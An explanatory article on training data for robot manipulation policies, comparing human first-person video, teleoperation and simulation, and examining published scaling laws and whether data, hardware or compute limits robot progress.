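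A policy can learn more from a recording that includes hand positions. GR00T 2 is a world-action model, which predicts both what the camera will see next and what the robot should do. *Ego4WAM* (2026) describes a similar model with one branch for each prediction. Video with hand positions can train both branches, because the hand's movement stands in for a robot's action, while plain video can train only the branch that predicts images. From plain video, a model can learn that a cup slides when someone pushes it, but it gets no direct example of the pushing movement.

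Software can add hand positions to plain video after recording, though with larger errors than a good sensor would give. Docca describes EgoHand, an open NVIDIA model that reconstructs three-dimensional hand motion. Any such software has to estimate where the fingers are when an object hides them, and Build AI's small images leave few pixels for each finger.

The footage that companies are processing may already exceed these totals. An American customer has asked TwelveLabs, a video-analysis company, to process at least 7.3 million hours a year for robot learning, according to 조 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화*. That is exactly 20,000 hours a day, so the figure is probably a daily rate multiplied by 365. Nobody knows how much of the footage will remain after filtering. Supply is also growing, as Memories.ai, founded by former Meta researchers, has opened a platform where gig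 workers film themselves for robot developers, according to Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*.

### Can human hours replace robot hours?

The most systematic test of scale comes from NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026). Its researchers pretrained policies on increasing amounts of first-person video, from 1,000 hours to the full 20,854. They had converted the recorded wrist and finger movements into actions for a robot hand. They then measured validation loss, the error in predicting movements in human recordings that the policy hadn't trained on. The loss followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours:

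L(D) = a − b log D

Here D is the number of hours, and a and b are fitted constants. Every doubling of the data lowers the loss by the same amount. The fit was very close, with an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would be perfect. But it is based on five dataset sizes, and a million hours is 48 times the largest. The line can't continue forever, since prediction error can't fall below zero.

Lower error on human recordings is only useful if robots also get better. NVIDIA tested whether they do on five tasks, including rolling up a shirt and putting it in a basket, using a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. Average task completion rose with the amount of human data, and NVIDIA says it more than doubled between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. The final policy's average success rate was 54 percent higher than that of a policy without pretraining. The final policy also had a middle stage of training on matched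 human and robot recordings, so this gain isn't due to human video alone.

GR00T 2 provides evidence from more tasks. 易 reports that the policy's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent as NVIDIA increased the amount of human video. Progress gives credit for partly finished tasks, so the robots did not necessarily complete 70 percent of them.

These experiments show that human data helps, but they don't compare it with the same spending on robot data. HumanNet comes closer to that comparison. Deng and Zhou trained one copy of a vision-language model on 1,000 hours of first-person video and another on 100 hours of data from a real robot. They then gave both copies an untrained component for producing actions and trained them on the same 34 hours of robot data, covering 100 tasks with 20 episodes each. The copy trained on human video matched the other's validation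 loss and was slightly better on several of the five groups of tasks.

No robot performed any tasks in this comparison, so it is weak evidence about success rates. Deng and Zhou also say that human video "substantially closes the gap" to a model trained on 20,000 hours of robot data. That comparison is uneven because that model kept its trained action component, while the others started with a new one.

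If ten hours of human video can replace one hour of robot data, the video is cheaper when it costs less than a tenth as much per hour. Robot data costs $330 to $570 an hour, so the video would have to cost less than $33 to $57. Internet footage should cost much less than that, but recordings by paid workers, at $48 to $84 an hour, might not. The ten-to-one ratio is uncertain because Deng and Zhou tested only one amount of each kind of data. Fewer than 1,000 hours of human video might have been enough, or the advantage might disappear with more robot data.

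Human recordings have most clearly replaced robot demonstrations of individual tasks. In one GR00T 2 experiment, a robot learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it from human demonstrations alone, and succeeded 65 percent of the time. But the robot still needed general movement data from its own body. On 50 tasks new to the robot, the success rate was 40 percent without demonstrations, 71 percent with one robot demonstration per task, and 95 percent with five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record.

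GR00T 2's training included 23,500 hours of teleoperation, so it can't show that pretraining works without robots. GEN-1 is better evidence, because it used no robot data before post-training and then needed only about one hour of it for each task. A more open test used a model pretrained only on the 50,000 hours of Open-HumanWAM-50K and then post-trained on robot data. The model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, but only 69 percent when the scenes were randomised, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026).

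### Simulated hours

Simulation requires neither a robot nor a person for each hour recorded. Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, has generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation across 94,200 environments. That is more hours than ABC-130K and 167 times as many environments as DROID has scenes, though with an average of less than four minutes per environment. The robotics company Skild has simulated 140 years of a single activity, soccer. That is 1.2 million hours, more than either of the million-hour video corpora.

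Simulated hours are cheap because a computer can run many copies of a robot at once, reset them instantly and run overnight. A thousand simulated robots moving at normal speed would play 140 years of soccer in 51 days, and faster simulation would shorten that. The main expenses are computing time and the labor of building the scenes, which engineers can reuse with different objects, lighting and starting positions.

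Walking suits this approach well because engineers know the robot's weight, joints and motors, and most of the contact is between its feet and the ground. The simulator can also score each attempt by checking whether the robot stayed upright and moved in the right direction. Engineers prepare the policy for real floors by varying the friction, slope and weight between attempts until the policy works under all of these conditions.

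Manipulation is harder to simulate because the robot has to deal with objects that the engineers didn't design. Whether a plug slides into a socket can depend on a fraction of a millimetre and on friction along several surfaces at once. Cloth and cables bend in countless ways, and a strawberry changes shape when gripped. A policy may learn a grip that works only because the simulator gets one of these details wrong. Someone also has to build each new scene and define success for each task. NVIDIA itself lists the gap between simulation and reality and the heavy manual engineering as weaknesses of conventional simulation.

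NVIDIA's DreamGen avoids much of that work by using a video-generating model instead of a physics simulator. Developers first adapt the model to videos of their robot. They then give it a starting image and an instruction, and it generates a video of the robot doing the task. Another model estimates the actions that would have caused the movement, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs of images and actions. Developers don't have to specify a towel's friction, but the generated towel may move unrealistically, and the estimated actions will contain the same mistake.

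Physics simulators are getting better at modelling contact. Docca reports that NVIDIA's Isaac Lab can now model cables, cloth and many-jointed hands, and that researchers are using simulation to teach robots to align gears and connect cables. MicroAGI has used simulation to train a version of GR00T 2 that swaps Ethernet cables with a YAM arm. The policy had learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of human video before its training in simulation began.

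## Is the amount of data what holds robots back?

More data usually makes robots better, but how much better depends on what the data contains. Recording a task in new places helps far more than repeating it in the same place, and a policy trained on 30,000 hours of data can still fail every time at a skill with few examples in that data. Larger models, better grippers and new training methods have also raised success rates, and in at least one well-known case they probably contributed more than the extra data.

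### New places and more repetitions

The most careful test comparing variety with repetition in training data is small by the standards of 2026. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes over 40,000 demonstrations collected with handheld grippers and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The researchers concentrated on two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. For each task they recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects, then in each of 32 environments, and then in each of 32 environments with a different object in each. They trained policies on parts of this data and tested them with unfamiliar objects, in unfamiliar places, or both. Testers gave up to three points for each step of a task, and the score S is the share of possible points earned.

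The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

1 − S = βN^(−α)

Here N is the number of objects, environments or pairs of the two, and β and α are fitted constants. For the mouse task with new objects in new places, β was 1.263 and α was 0.683, so each doubling of N cut the shortfall from a perfect score by about 38 percent. The formula gives a score of about 0.88 for 32 pairs. Lin and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. At the 50 demonstrations per pair they recommend, that is about 60,000 demonstrations of one simple task. They didn't test this prediction, and each curve has only six data points.

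Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or 400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. Once there were enough environments, adding more objects to each one also made little difference. With 16 environments, policies for pouring water scored 0.74 with one object per environment and 0.73 with four.

The likely reason is that a policy learns to ignore only what varies in its training data. If every demonstration takes place on the same white table, the policy may rely on the white background to find the mouse. Another hundred demonstrations on that table won't correct this, but a few on a wooden one might.

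Varied data can also be quick to collect. Four people recorded enough data in one afternoon for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Across all four tasks, policies succeeded in 85 to 92.5 percent of attempts in eight unfamiliar environments. But each policy could do only one task, so we can't infer from the study how much data a robot would need to do a thousand tasks.

### Many skills at once

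AgiBot tested a much wider range of skills in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026). It trained versions of a policy on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data and gave each version 100 tasks in unfamiliar scenes, without demonstrations of those tasks. On the robot that supplied more than half of the data, the average success rate rose from 17.1 percent to 22.6, 27.3 and finally 44.1 percent. The versions with more data also trained for longer, so data wasn't the only difference between them. Even the 300-hour version started from components already trained on 39,000 hours of video and 32,000 hours of robot movements.

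Results varied widely between skills, and the hours recorded for each skill explain much of the variation. The policy had 824 hours of wiping data and succeeded at wiping 77 percent of the time. It had 65 hours of sweeping, a similar motion, and succeeded 3 percent of the time. It had 16 hours of zipping and failed all 240 trials. Across 19 groups of skills, ten times as many hours were associated with about seven times the odds of success. Part of this association may exist because people record fewer examples of difficult tasks. But the success rate for straightening objects stayed at zero with 5,000 hours of total data and reached 30 percent with 30,000, so a skill that looks impossible in a small experiment may just need more data.

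More data also helped in other experiments. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates rose consistently as data from two-armed robots grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *Scaling Dexterous Manipulation via Action Representation Pretraining* (2026) found that success rates in simulated tasks rose from 40.9 to 57.8 percent as human data grew from 10 to 500 hours. However, it cautions that more data doesn't necessarily help and that the behaviours in the data may matter too.

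### What GEN-0's scaling law predicts

Generalist published a data scaling law with GEN-0 in November 2025:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of action trajectories used in pretraining. L is the error in predicting the next action on a particular set of tasks, after a fixed amount of post-training. D_c and α are fitted constants. The error equals 1 when D equals D_c, and each doubling of D multiplies the error by 2^(−α).

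Halving the error takes four times as much data if α is 0.5, but about a thousand times as much if α is 0.1. The text of the announcement gives no value for either constant, so readers can't calculate from it how much data a task would need. The formula also allows the error to fall towards zero, which can't happen with real demonstrations. Two people in the same situation may reach for a cup with different hands, and no policy can predict which.

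In the experiments behind the law, Generalist pretrained policies on different amounts of its wearable-device data, then post-trained each on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. Prediction error fell on all 16 as pretraining data increased. Success rates in blind tests on real robots also rose, even with only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The best policies used the full pretraining dataset and all 550-plus hours of task data, and reached success rates of 99 percent on some tasks. More pretraining therefore improved results from the same amount of task data, but adding task data still helped.

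The model also had to be large enough to benefit from more data. GEN-0 models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as pretraining continued, which Generalist calls ossification. Models with six and seven billion parameters did better. A researcher who tested only the smallest model could have concluded that more data didn't help.

### Does a smaller error mean a better robot?

Prediction error takes little effort to measure, but it can be a poor guide to success because it averages over every moment of a task, and most moments are easy. A robot may copy a person's movements almost perfectly for a minute, then miss a socket by two millimetres. Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often didn't correlate with performance on real robots.

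In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on the same demonstrations of plugging in a phone charger. One was built on a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters and the other on a DeepSeek model with 552 billion. The two policies had similar prediction errors, but the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with the smaller model and 9 of 10 with the larger one. All the failures happened while the robot was inserting the plug.

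In the EgoScale experiments, by contrast, NVIDIA mainly varied the amount of data and found that prediction error tracked robot performance closely. A scaling law for prediction error may therefore be useful for deciding how much data to add to an existing system, but much less useful for comparing different systems.

### From 64 to 99 percent

GEN-1, Generalist's next model, succeeded in 99 percent of attempts at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 had averaged 64 percent on these tasks, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining had averaged 19 percent. The rise from 19 to 64 percent is good evidence that pretraining works. The further rise to 99 percent is harder to explain, because Generalist nearly doubled the data but also used more compute, improved its pretraining methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs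 on the robot.

Failures fell from 36 percent to 1 percent while the corpus grew about 1.85 times, from 270,000 hours to just over 500,000. On the steepest curve that Lin and colleagues measured, that much growth in data alone would have reduced failures only to about 21 percent. This is a rough estimate and could be well off, because the curve counts environments instead of hours and comes from different tasks. Still, it suggests that the other changes caused most of the drop.

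The same problem affects most comparisons between companies. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that was trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world manipulation and averaged 75 percent on four difficult tasks, compared with 40 percent for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The two models differ in much more than their data, so we can't tell from the gap how much the extra hours helped.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, shows how little data a new task can require. The developers put a recording of one demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then attempted the task without any change to the model's parameters, and succeeded 59 percent of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data raised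 the average to 83 percent.

Those updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15 percent, which suggests the model already had most of the skills it needed. These success rates are too low for most paid work, and the tasks are short and simple. But if the results extend to longer tasks, companies could put most of their effort into building one broad corpus and record only a few minutes of data for each new job. The experiment doesn't show how large that corpus must be, and Generalist changed the model's architecture during its eight months of pretraining.

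Knowledge from text and images can also replace some demonstrations. In one set of simulated tasks in Yu and colleagues' study, the policy with the 552-billion-parameter model succeeded 87.8 percent of the time after 10 demonstrations per task, while the policy with the 2-billion-parameter model reached 85.6 percent after 50. The advantage shrank as data increased, and with 50 demonstrations the largest model did no better than one with 32 billion parameters. Training on robot data also helped smaller models. A policy built on π0.5, which had already trained on large amounts of robot data, plugged in the real charger in 8 of 10 attempts, too close to the other approach's 9 of 10 to say which is better.

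### How does a million hours compare with text?

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. In an interview published in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he describes the same figure as reading time for text alone. He doesn't show the calculation, but some round numbers give a similar answer. Suppose that a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and that a word averages 1.3 tokens. At 250 words a minute, the reading time is

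15 × 10¹² ÷ 1.3 ÷ 250 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁰ minutes

or about 88,000 years without a break. A million hours is only 114 years. The assumption of 15 trillion may even be low, since Potter writes that the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens.

Goldberg wrote that the largest teleoperated dataset held about one year of data, and that at this rate it would take 100,000 years to close the gap. Collection is now much faster. Generalist collects 10,000 hours a week, or 59 years of data a year, which would close the gap in about 1,700 years. At 7.3 million hours a year, the amount of footage one customer has asked TwelveLabs to process, it would take 120 years. These are recordings of people, though, and Goldberg considers movements extracted from internet video too imprecise for robot learning. NVIDIA's results suggest that this was too pessimistic about human video in general, at least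 when the recordings include tracked hands.

Counting tokens can reverse the comparison. A million hours at 30 frames a second is 108 billion frames. At 256 tokens per frame, that is about 28 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as in the text. But developers can choose very different numbers of tokens per frame. *GE-Act 2.0* uses 24, and two other image encoders it tests use 16 times as many.

| Way of counting | Text | A million hours of video |
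|---|---|---|
| Time to read or watch | 88,000 years | 114 years |
| Tokens, at 24 per frame | 15 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| Tokens, at 256 per frame | 15 trillion | 28 trillion |
| Tokens, at 384 per frame | 15 trillion | 41 trillion |

The extra tokens help surprisingly little. When AgiBot's team used each encoder to work out a robot's actions from images, the error was 13 to 31 percent higher with 24 tokens than with 384.

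The number of different environments and the hours recorded for each skill are probably more useful for predicting what a robot will be able to do than years of reading time or tokens, neither of which measures how much a robot can learn. Reading time depends on how fast people read, and children learn to talk without 88,000 years of reading. Token counts rise with the frame rate, as frame counts do. Both measures also give the thousandth folding of the same shirt as much weight as the first.

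### What else could be holding robots back?

Goldberg expects that training on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. Until then, he wants companies to combine learning with conventional engineering, such as planning movements from geometry, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can collect data while they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose parcel sorters use this approach, so he has a commercial interest in it. To broaden the data, he suggests expanding gradually into similar jobs, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting parcels to stacking them.

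Roboticists debated this question at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the debate, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the main arguments. Russ Tedrake, who argued for data, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As its training data grew, it began to recover from mistakes without being programmed to. Leslie Kaelbling replied that without mathematical models, engineers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard added that real-world data is scarce and that physical tasks vary endlessly.

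The growth in data since then has weakened the argument that robots have too little of it, but Kaelbling's objection still applies. A robot that folds boxes with 99 percent success will fail about once in every 100 boxes. More data may make failures rarer without helping engineers predict when the next one will happen. Unpredictable failures are tolerable in a robot that folds boxes, but they could injure someone if the robot lifts patients.

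Generalist titled one section of its GEN-0 announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". That claim is more plausible for Generalist, which has an unusually large corpus, than for robotics as a whole. Generalist also reports in the announcement that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, so a company could have many hours of data and still lack the right kind. Generalist later nearly doubled its corpus, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99 percent on every task.

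Hardware can matter more than data. In the *GE-Act 2.0* tests, a robot that supplied less than 2 percent of the training data was better at shaking and stirring than the robot that supplied more than half. *GE-Act 2.0* reports that the robot with more data often dropped large cups, while the other had a wider gripper and held them securely.

Touch is a problem of both hardware and data. More video wouldn't record how hard a person squeezes a key or pushes a plug. Tedrake argues for data but also wants robots to have force and touch sensors. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that precision and the ability to handle new situations are largely separate problems, so data collected for variety may do little to improve precision.

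Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, identify transfer to new objects, places and tasks as the main bottleneck. Warehouse robots can pick items with over 99 percent reliability because engineers can arrange the building around them. But Physical Intelligence averaged only about 52 percent success on a set of difficult household tasks, such as using a key. Few demonstrations by any company test new objects or rooms. More varied data should help with transfer, as it did for pouring water, so this view is compatible with the idea that robots lack the right data.

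Training methods may also have to change. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post written after the debate, predicts that data will solve robotics "eventually", but also that teleoperation will reach its limits and robots will then have to improve through their own attempts.

### Is computing power the limit?

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest manipulation models were trained with about 1 percent of the compute used for frontier AI models, based on trend lines at 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations for manipulation and 2.2 × 10²⁶ for the frontier. The manipulation figure includes the compute used to train any language or image model that a policy builds on. The largest known training effort specific to robotics used about 10²³ operations, or 0.05 percent of the frontier figure.

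Many of the strongest manipulation models came from companies that also built much larger language models. Those companies could have used more compute if they had expected it to help, which suggests that something else was the limit. Epoch AI concluded that scarce data was a key constraint, but it based this on conversations with roboticists and public comments, and it adds that hardware may also play a role.

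The 1 percent figure probably no longer holds for the largest systems. Epoch AI counts the compute used to train every parameter that affects the robot's actions, and in ScaleVLA those parameters include much of a 552-billion-parameter model. Yu and colleagues also cite studies in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly. Counting Astra as a manipulation model would close the gap. The think tank FAI argues in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) that such models could improve robots faster than robotics scaling laws suggest.

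Robotics companies may be using far more compute to train on robot data than they did in 2025, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much more. ScaleVLA left the DeepSeek model unchanged and trained only the much smaller part that produces actions. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have updated its 0.05 percent figure, and Generalist reports GEN-0's compute only relative to its own largest model.
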